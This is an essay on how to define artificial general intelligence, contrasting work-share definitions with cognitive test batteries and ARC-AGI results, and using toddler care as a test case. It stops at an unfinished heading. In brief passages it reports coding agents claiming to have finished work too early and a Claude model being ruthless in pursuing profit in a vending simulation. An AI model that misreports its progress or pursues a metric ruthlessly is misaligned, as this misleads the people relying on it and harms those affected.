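# Childcare as a test of artificial general intelligence: definitions based on work and definitions based on benchmarks

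## What is being defined, and the ways proposed to measure it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's. People who use the term agree on little else. Some judge breadth by the share of human work a machine could take over, and others by its scores on tests of reasoning and memory. A third group would pick one ordinary job that draws on many abilities and see whether the machine can do it. Looking after a small child is such a job. Nearly any adult can do it, it pays badly or not at all, and most standard AI tests leave it out.

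In 2026 these measures diverged. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran those checks the day after the announcement. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun.

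Yet nobody trusts a machine alone with a toddler. One reason is physical. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, report that the humanoid robots meant for homes are still prototypes, with hands far less dexterous than human ones. A robotics director at Google DeepMind told an interviewer that he expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. The other reason is reliability. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, describes footage of one such mistake, in which a humanoid accidentally kicked a child in the chest, though a single accident is little evidence of how often robots fail.

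A system that helped settle a mathematical question open for 167 years cannot do the work of a teenage babysitter. A definition of general intelligence could classify this system as already general and lacking only a body, or as a brilliant specialist. The choice depends on several distinctions that public argument tends to blur, and on the meaning of the term, which has varied since people first used it.

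### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He cared whether such systems could replace people at work, regardless of whether they were conscious. He had in mind work organised by states and firms, and none of his examples takes place in a home.

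Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and others later came up with it independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Goertzel dates the book to 2005; citations usually give 2007.) Goertzel liked the echo of the *g* factor, the statistical quantity psychologists use to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He also admitted that no real intelligence is completely general. By the mid-2000s, the term already had both Gubrud's reading, which was based on work, and one rooted in mental testing.

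In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes the early users of the term AGI as a small community of researchers who thought their field had lost its ambition, and he argues that the meaning has drifted since. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. On this view, the Riemann proof is evidence of a very high level of intelligence but doesn't settle how general that intelligence is.

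Companies then took the term over. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by economically valuable work and made it the company's mission. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also cites stated intentions to build it from Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. For a while the term had legal force. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still withhold the name from OpenAI's GPT-6, traces a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. The contract did not define the term. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, profits of around $100 billion. From October 2025 an independent panel had to confirm any declaration, and in April 2026 the two companies replaced the triggers with fixed dates. A few months later, OpenAI's president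 welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Despite the large sums at stake, these changes are hard to see as progress towards a sharper concept.

### What a claim about AGI has to specify

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as changing a nappy or cutting grapes so that a two-year-old will not choke on them. A job is the set of tasks one person is responsible for, together with noticing which task comes next. An occupation, such as "childcare worker", is a category statisticians use to group similar jobs. A machine could manage every task on a written list and still fail at the job, because much of minding a toddler is noticing that something not on the list is about to happen.

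Forecasts depend heavily on which of these units is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is strange, because occupations consist of tasks and the two questions are therefore nearly the same. The likely reason is that people picture different things when they hear "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues instead explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't seem right, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

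In practice, what a system can do (its capability) differs from what people use it for (its adoption). Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then it enters widely used products; then it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into gains across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. In childcare, adoption could lag behind capability or run ahead of it. Parents might refuse a robot that had been proved safe, and many already leave a child with a tablet, which cannot look after them.

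A definition based on what a machine is "able to do" also needs a success rate. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate may be useful for a draft report that someone will read through anyway, but even 80 per cent would be unacceptable in a babysitter. A claim that a machine "can do" childcare therefore means very little without a limit on how often and how badly the machine may fail.

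A definition, a test and a forecast target are also different things. A definition states what general intelligence is, and a test is a procedure whose result counts as evidence of it. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine walks into an average American home and makes coffee. Making coffee is a proxy for general intelligence, chosen because a machine that can cope with a strange kitchen can probably cope with much else. Proxies tend to replace the property they were chosen to measure. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, recall the psychologist Edwin Boring's complaint in 1923 that intelligence had become whatever the intelligence tests test.

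A forecast target is even narrower, because a third party must be able to judge whether it has been met. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Sarma and colleagues point out that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do, which probably makes its dates earlier than those from surveys. The 2033 date is therefore not a forecast of when machines will be able to do most human work.

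The ability to look after a toddler could be a *necessary* condition for general intelligence, a *sufficient* one, or both. If it is necessary, a machine without it is not general, whatever theorems it has proved. If it is sufficient, a machine that has it is general even if it knows no algebra. Proving the Riemann hypothesis cannot be necessary, because then no human would ever have qualified. It is also doubtful as a sufficient condition, since programs that can do nothing else already beat people at chess, which was once thought to require great intellect. Agüera y Arcas claims that mastering language is sufficient. He calls language "AGI-complete" because a machine that has mastered it can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. Musser notes that patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, so human psychology lends the claim little support,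 and it has to rest on how language models work.

### Which humans set the standard

Definitions of "human-level" AI differ in which humans they use for comparison. Experts in an early survey, which Sarma and colleagues quote, were asked about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as "a typical human". A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety used a well-educated adult instead, and Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5, the best model the team tested in 2025, scored 57 per cent. METR requires expert-level performance across the vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects. Some forecasters go further and require a system to match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom even includes the combined intellectual capability of all humanity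 in the comparison. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed levels instead of a single standard, from parity with unskilled people to outperforming all skilled people.

Demanding definitions of artificial general intelligence require a machine to do anything that *any* human can do, so it would have to match the best surgeon, the best translator and the best number theorist all at once. No person has ever met that standard. People are the only agreed examples of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes them measures something other than general intelligence.

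The argument for the higher standards is that expert-level ability has larger consequences. Exceptional people do most of the research that changes the world, so knowing that a machine has matched the median adult is of little use to someone worried about automated weapons design or runaway AI research. That is a good reason to track expert-level ability, but a weaker reason to call it "general", since a machine could reach it in the dangerous fields alone. The typical adult seems the better standard for judging whether a machine has the kind of breadth that people have. Childcare also matters most under that standard, because typical adults can do it but cannot do research mathematics.

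A definition must also settle whether to include embodied tasks, which require acting physically in the world, such as lifting a child out of the bath. The Google DeepMind levels exclude them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this unexplained, since physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones, and they see it as a judgement that mental work is worth more. The exclusion still has some justification, because a person with paralysed arms cannot lift a toddler but is no less intelligent for that. Such a person can tell someone else when to lift the child and when to leave the child alone, which suggests that judgement and physical handling in childcare should be marked separately.

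### Three quantities with similar names

Definitions by the share of human labour that machines can replace (labour-share criteria, for short) come in two forms, and public discussion mixes up at least three numbers behind them. The wage-weighted share of work that a system *could* do is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hours people spent on task $i$ in some base year, $w_i$ is the hourly wage, and $c_i$ is 1 if the system can do the task to the required standard and 0 if it cannot. Put in place of $c_i$ the fraction of the task that machines have in fact taken over, and the result is the share of work that the system *does* do. Labour's share of national income is a third thing: all wages divided by all income, with profits and rents included in the total.

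An invented economy shows how much the three measures can differ. Eight people do office work for 60,000 a year each, and two look after children for 30,000 each. Wages total 540,000 and owners of capital receive another 360,000, so labour's share of income is 60 per cent. A new machine can do all the office work but none of the childcare. It *could* do 89 per cent of the work measured by wages (480,000 of 540,000), or 80 per cent measured by headcount. Employers give it the work of two office staff, so it *does* 22 per cent measured by wages. If those two people remain out of work and the machine's owners keep their former pay, labour's share falls to 47 per cent. If they find new jobs at the old wage, total income grows to 1,020,000 and labour's share is 53 per cent, even though the machine is the same. None of these figures includes unpaid childcare by parents.

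A work-share criterion sets its threshold, the level at which a system counts as generally intelligent, on the first number. An income-share criterion sets it on a fall in the third. That fall can also have causes unrelated to AI, such as rising rents, and a law requiring human staff could delay it for years. METR lists other definitions by economic effect, including $100 billion in profits and 10 per cent annual growth in world output. These have the same weakness when used to measure what a machine can do, though they may measure exactly what an investor or a finance ministry wants to know.

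### Four views

Under the work-based definition, a system is generally intelligent once it can do most of what people get paid to do. Defenders of cognitive testing would rather measure reasoning, memory, perception and other faculties separately and compare the results with those of people. A third proposal is to test a system on one demanding ordinary job, on the grounds that general intelligence shows in everyday competence. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, comes close to this view when he puts "deftly parenting their children" ahead of the talents of chess grandmasters and Nobel laureates. Some people would drop the single threshold for AGI and report what a system can do, how reliably and under what conditions.

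## The view that general intelligence is the ability to do most paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader of AI research, published the essay "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. The Foresight Institute's blog post *robo habilis* quotes his proposal at length.

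Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His essay's sample of 22 appears again in his lecture slides, Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. It includes financial examiner, proofreader, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor, and at least eight of the 22 are mainly manual. Childcare is missing (the "nursery worker" grows plants), but home health aide is there, and that job also involves washing, lifting and watching over someone. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of this work. He would ask them what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of it.

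Nilsson argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that could be taught any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than 1,500 programs for 1,500 jobs. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows why this requirement matters. It describes a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day and would be superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. Suppose engineers kept adding programs until the bundle covered every title in the Job Bank. It would score 100 per cent on Nilsson's fraction but fail at the first new kind of job.

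Teachability also answers the complaint that the employment test is unfair. MIRI suggests running the test as a set of vocational exams, one for each job on an agreed list, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. No single person could pass them all, but many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and a machine that never sleeps could train much faster. The fair comparison is therefore between what a person and a machine could each learn to do. A parent can show a new babysitter in ten minutes where the plasters are and which child bolts towards the road. Under Nilsson's proposal, a machine should be able to learn from such instruction too.

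### Later definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported this wording when the charter came out that April. The definition is close to Nilsson's, but it raises the standard from "acceptably" to "outperform" and adds a requirement for autonomy. It doesn't require that anyone be able to teach the systems a new job. Since "systems" is plural, a company could arguably meet the definition with a separate system for each trade, which Nilsson hoped to avoid. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "generally smarter than humans", which is a claim about cognition and doesn't mention work.

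Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter terms. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), "high-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" applies the same standard to whole occupations. The 2023 survey's median estimates for these milestones were 2047 and 2116, but these estimates are not stable. Sarma and colleagues note that they were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous survey, and that different framings of the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

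Forecasters often prefer to define AGI by the percentage of jobs it could do. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, someone defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. A more careful definition would also specify which year's jobs count, for instance 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

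| Definition | How much work | Standard | Must it be cheaper? | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | A fraction of all jobs, as a measure of progress | Acceptable | Not stated | Included |
| OpenAI's charter | "Most" economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than workers | Yes | Included |
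| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than workers | Yes | Included |
| 90 per cent of knowledge work | 90 per cent of jobs of one kind | Able to do the job | Not stated | Mostly excluded |

### The work-share criterion as a formula

All of these are versions of one idea, the wage-weighted share of work that a system could do. The earlier formula for that share needs one more condition, on cost. A task now counts only if the system can do it at human quality and at no greater cost than a worker:

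$$S = \frac{\sum_i a_i\, w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i h_i}, \qquad a_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_i \ge q_i^{*} \text{ and } k_i \le w_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hours $h_i$ and hourly wages $w_i$ are defined as before. The quality of the system's work is $q_i$, the quality of a human worker's is $q_i^{*}$, and $k_i$ is the cost of having the system do what a worker does in an hour. The system counts as generally intelligent once $S$ reaches a threshold $\theta$.

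Whether a system can do "most" paid work depends on the threshold $\theta$. If desk work earned 70 per cent of all wages, a system without a body could pass at a threshold of 50 per cent but would fail at 90. The answer also depends on whether the unit is a task or a job. If every job consisted of ten equally paid tasks and a system could do nine of them in each job, it could do 90 per cent of tasks but no whole job. The formula above counts tasks, but Nilsson counted jobs and would have scored this system at zero.

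On the work-based view, the obvious people for a machine to "outperform" are those who now hold the job, but it is less clear by how much. Sarma and colleagues ask for performance "at or above human level" in their own definition. Nilsson's word "acceptably" seems closer to how an employer would decide, because many employers would take a slightly worse proofreader at a hundredth of the price. A strict reading of "outperform" would exclude machines that replace people in this way.

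The cost condition makes a low-paid job harder to count as automatable, however well a machine does it. In the earlier invented economy, eight office workers earn 60,000 a year and two childcare workers earn 30,000. A new machine might do both jobs as well as people do, at 40,000 a year for each worker it could replace. Only the office work would count, because the machine costs more than a childcare worker. $S$ would be 89 per cent, the same as for a machine that can do the office work but can't look after children at all.

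The largest of these choices may be whether to count physical work. If a definition covers only "knowledge work", it isn't clear where to draw the boundary. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asks whether plumbing is knowledge work, since a plumber needs a lot of knowledge but also other things. There are good reasons to track desk work separately, as software can spread through offices much faster than robots can spread through homes. But a definition with this restriction is no longer about most work. It would exclude more than a third of Nilsson's sample. That would be especially bad for anyone who favours the work-based view for the variety of work it includes.

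### The case for judging machines by their work

A test made up of many different jobs is hard to pass with shortcuts. MIRI observes that an AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign that AGI had arrived. Google built one partly by mapping almost every road and car park in the country in great detail beforehand, a shortcut that scientist would probably not have thought of. Any single task may have a shortcut like this, but a detailed road map doesn't help with the work of a paralegal or a dishwasher. A system that could do 1,500 jobs would need either 1,500 shortcuts or something that deserves to be called general ability.

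Paid work is also judged by people outside AI research. When researchers write a test for AI, they decide what counts as a good answer, and they may choose questions that are easy to mark. A hotel that hires a lodging manager has its own reasons to care whether guests get their rooms. Payment is an imperfect sign of value, since people pay for plenty of bad work and nobody pays parents to look after their own children. But it does show that someone outside the AI field wanted the result enough to pay for it.

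A test based on paid work is also hard to pass by memorising answers. A language model may have seen thousands of old exam papers in training, but none of them includes the double-booked wedding that a lodging manager has to sort out next Saturday. If testers follow MIRI and replace each job with a vocational exam, they lose this advantage, because developers can prepare machines for that exam as they do for any other benchmark. Trials on the job keep the advantage but cost much more to run.

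Finally, people care when AGI will come in large part because of its effect on work. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Am I Stronger Yet?) argues that the key question is now whether an AI can hold down a job, rather than whether it can think. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) warns that human-like AI could concentrate wealth and power if it replaces workers instead of making them more productive, and that people without power would then have no way to improve their position. A government worried about this would learn more from the share of work that machines can do than from their scores on a memory test.

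Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that most definitions of AGI suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it, citing OpenAI's charter among their examples. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest when a company sells software that does people's work. Aguilera Briones seems right to draw the more limited conclusion that a criterion is less fit to serve as a public standard when its author profits from it, but isn't false for that reason. Nilsson, an academic, proposed much the same criterion ten years before OpenAI existed.

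### Whether Claude Opus 4.5 qualified

At the start of 2026, two writers on AI disagreed about whether a system on the market already met the charter's definition. One was Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and worked for the Executive Office of the President during 2025. *Among the Agents*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, lists what he did in a month with coding agents, which are language models that operate a computer on the user's behalf. He relied most on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The agents automated his invoices, simulated hydrological systems, replicated three machine-learning papers and built a model to predict American corn yields. He believed they met "some definitions" of AGI, though he did not specify which, and called them "infant AGI".

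According to *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), Ball had also made the stronger claim that Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter on the future of AI, disagreed. She wrote that people do useful cognitive tasks that Opus 4.5 could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She doubted that better prompts or software around the model would close the gap. AI agents could beat human experts at one-off tasks, but she thought they failed more often on long, open-ended projects because they were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

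Ball's list is good evidence of breadth. Nobody had built a special program for corn yields or invoices, and one general-purpose agent could work on either. The list is weaker evidence for the charter's other requirements. Every item on it is work done at a computer, which leaves out a great deal of economically valuable work. Ball's own account also casts doubt on the agents' autonomy. He found that they tended to say they had finished too early, so he had them first write plans, lists of features and ways to check that each feature worked. Under the charter's literal wording, Cotra had the stronger argument. If "work" had meant "work at a computer", their arguments would have been much more evenly matched.

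Her vending machine example was soon outdated. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, Zvi describes how the next version of the model ran a simulated vending business. It was told that only its bank balance at the end of the year would count, and it was extraordinarily ruthless in pursuing profit. A simulation is easier than a real shop, and in July Wiblin (2026) still listed complex real-world tasks among the models' key gaps, after looking at experiments that included a real café and shop managed by AI. But a critic who relies on one task that machines can't do yet will soon have to find another.

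Cotra's underlying explanation, that Opus 4.5 couldn't learn on the job, is harder to refute. It concerns something close to what Nilsson asked for, because an employee who can't learn on the job is not educable in his sense. If she was right about that weakness, Opus 4.5 would have failed the employment test as he intended it, even if it scored high on the fraction of jobs it could do. OpenAI's definition doesn't require a system to be educable, so the two of them ended up comparing lists of tasks. Cotra didn't think the label was the most interesting thing to argue about, and proposed a different milestone, an AI population that could sustain itself without people.

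### Ability and the economics of deployment

The main conceptual objection to the work-based view is that it mixes a claim about cognition with the economics of deployment. People ordinarily understand intelligence as a property of the system, but whether it pays to use the system for a job also depends on wages, electricity prices and the law. If carers' pay doubled, $S$ could rise even if no machine had changed.

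Comparative advantage, a standard idea in economics that Foresight Institute applies to robots, makes the problem worse. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either write 50 reports or mind two children, while a person can either write one report or mind one child. Each hour the machine spends on childcare means 50 fewer reports from the machine, and frees two people who can write only two. While machines are scarce and people still want the reports, owners will use the machines to write them and people will go on minding the children. The machine would be too expensive for childcare because it is so good at writing reports. Under the cost condition, childcare would then count against the machine's generality.

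The same confusion affects forecasts. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten who read the 25 per cent forecast replied that, if it were right, employment in knowledge fields should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet on it at three to one. A forecaster could be right about the ability and still lose that bet. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, attributes the lag between capability and adoption to procurement rules, organisational inertia, and the difficulty of redesigning work around a new tool. Yet Aguilera Briones finds that, without evidence that machines are replacing labour, the economic definitions can't be used to decide whether machines have general intelligence.

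Nilsson anticipated part of this objection. MIRI notes that he first required programs to perform people's jobs, but later in the essay changed the test to whether we have the capability to automate those jobs, even if nobody has done so. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. This change is the best reply available to people who hold the view, because slow adoption, union contracts and nervous customers no longer affect whether a system meets the definition. It only has to be able to do the job if someone gave it the job.

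The reply deals less fully with cost. Nilsson's test has no explicit price condition, so a defender can drop $k_i \le w_i$ from the formula and report costs separately. This separates ability from cost, but it weakens the argument that the criterion tracks the consequences for workers. A machine that could do every job at a million dollars an hour would count as generally intelligent but would put almost nobody out of work. The criterion has to include price to track those consequences, and the result then depends partly on the economy.

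Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* argues that business people will not hesitate to replace workers with cheaper machines. If so, when someone claims that machines can do a job but employers are slow to adopt them, the delay is a reason to doubt the claim. This inference is fairly reliable for proofreading, where a publisher can run the machine alongside a human for a month and compare the results at little risk, but it is unreliable for childcare, where parents may refuse even a capable machine. A trial would also be hard to arrange, because showing that a machine can look after a toddler by itself eventually requires leaving a toddler alone with it.

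## The view that general intelligence is shown by tests of cognitive ability

Researchers who prefer tests of cognitive ability think of general intelligence as a property of a mind. They measure it roughly as psychologists do in people, by setting tasks that draw on different abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and comparing the scores with human ones. These tests don't require leaving a toddler alone with a machine, and their results don't depend on what carers are paid. The researchers disagree about what to test. Some have adapted a century of human intelligence testing into a battery for machines, while others think tests should measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

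### A battery based on human intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a single well-educated adult, not all such adults combined. But a college degree alone wouldn't earn anyone 100 per cent, because a full score requires mastery of every ability on their list.

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through factor analysis. They gave many people many different tests, looked at which scores tended to rise and fall together, and attributed each cluster of scores to an underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing beneath it, and narrow abilities such as scanning a maze for a path at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities and made each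 worth 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
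| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List ways to get a reluctant child to go to school | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot the odd one out in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
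| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 improved most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a grocery list from an earlier conversation or following a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. The team scored only these two models, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

A total score can hide a zero on one ability. Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 on each of ten abilities, while system B scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on long-term memory storage. Both total 90. If a parent tells both systems on Monday that the child is allergic to nuts, A will probably remember on Tuesday, but B will not and could make the child a peanut butter sandwich. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which a system scores 90 per cent but has no memory, which they call a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing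 the score for each ability alongside the total.

They also compare the mind to an engine that its weakest part holds back. If that is right, adding up the points is the wrong way to combine them, since addition lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean is less forgiving. With $x_j$ as the points for ability $j$, the two measures are

$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{10} x_j, \qquad G = 10\left(\prod_{j=1}^{10} x_j\right)^{1/10}$$

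System A scores 90 on both. System B scores 90 on $T$ and 0 on $G$, and the 0 seems to be a better indication of how well it would do as a babysitter. But $G$ is also flawed, since GPT-5 would score 0 and a single point for memory storage would raise that to about 49. Neither number is much use without the profile of scores.

Developers often work around a missing ability by using another. They give a model without lasting memory a very long text to read before each answer, or attach a search tool to a model that recalls facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make systems look more general than they are. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it breaks down once a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated detail. That is a fair complaint about how well the workaround performs, but it is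 less clear that using one should count against a system in principle. People keep diaries and shopping lists too, and a parent who cares whether a sandwich is safe would not much mind if the babysitter had to look it up.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the programming library Keras, argued in 2019 that intelligence is, in Huxiu's summary, the efficient learning of things that nobody has taught you, and that a bigger model or more training data does not amount to it. He co-founded the organisation ARC Prize, which runs tests based on this idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Nilsson wanted machines to be educable so that they could do many jobs, whereas Chollet considers being educable the whole of general intelligence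 and the jobs incidental.

In the first two versions of his test, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every closed shape fills with the colour of its outline. The rules vary from task to task, so memorised answers are of little use. Children can solve these puzzles, but even with prize money on offer, the best machine score on the first version after five years was only just over half.

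Machines have since improved quickly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and that the best scored 24 per cent. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games. At each step, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, guess what the shapes are and what counts as winning, and revise those guesses as the game responds. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time.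 To set this baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level in no more actions than that median.

In the spring, the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 0.5 per cent.

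| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard software | Software suited to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last two columns differ in what the model may carry over from one move to the next. The standard software keeps only the notes the model wrote. The other software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should not need these additions, but reports both scores.

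With this help, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Efficiency can also be measured by cost and by training data. The highest-scoring run cost almost $19,000, whereas human participants received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, and the model had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage of that training by building the games from basic concepts that people already have, so that knowledge gained from text should help little.

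ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which childcare lacks. The result is still relevant to the Hendrycks battery, where puzzles of this kind count as on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 lost three of the ten points for this ability, on induction and adapting to feedback, and a model like Astra would presumably recover at least some of them. The result doesn't suggest a similar gain in memory. Astra made up a compact notation for the games it played, but Huxiu notes that it discards such notation after use and doesn't build on it from task to task.

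### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI, co-written by Shane Legg, who had suggested that name. According to Huxiu, the framework divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It compares machines with ordinary people on each. DeepMind thought that five of the ten most lacked tools and standards, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five.

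Leading models showed the same unevenness that Hendrycks and colleagues found. They were ahead of most people in mathematics, memory for facts and pattern recognition, but behind at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and understanding social situations.

For childcare, DeepMind's separate category for social cognition is an improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skill across other abilities, counting understanding what someone else believes as reasoning, cognitive empathy as common-sense knowledge, and reading emotion in a face as visual perception. A system that failed every task testing these three skills would lose at most 8 points out of 100. The same weakness would be easy to see under DeepMind's scheme. But that scheme is less finished, and a separate category is useful only if there is a good test for it.

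### The argument that present systems already qualify

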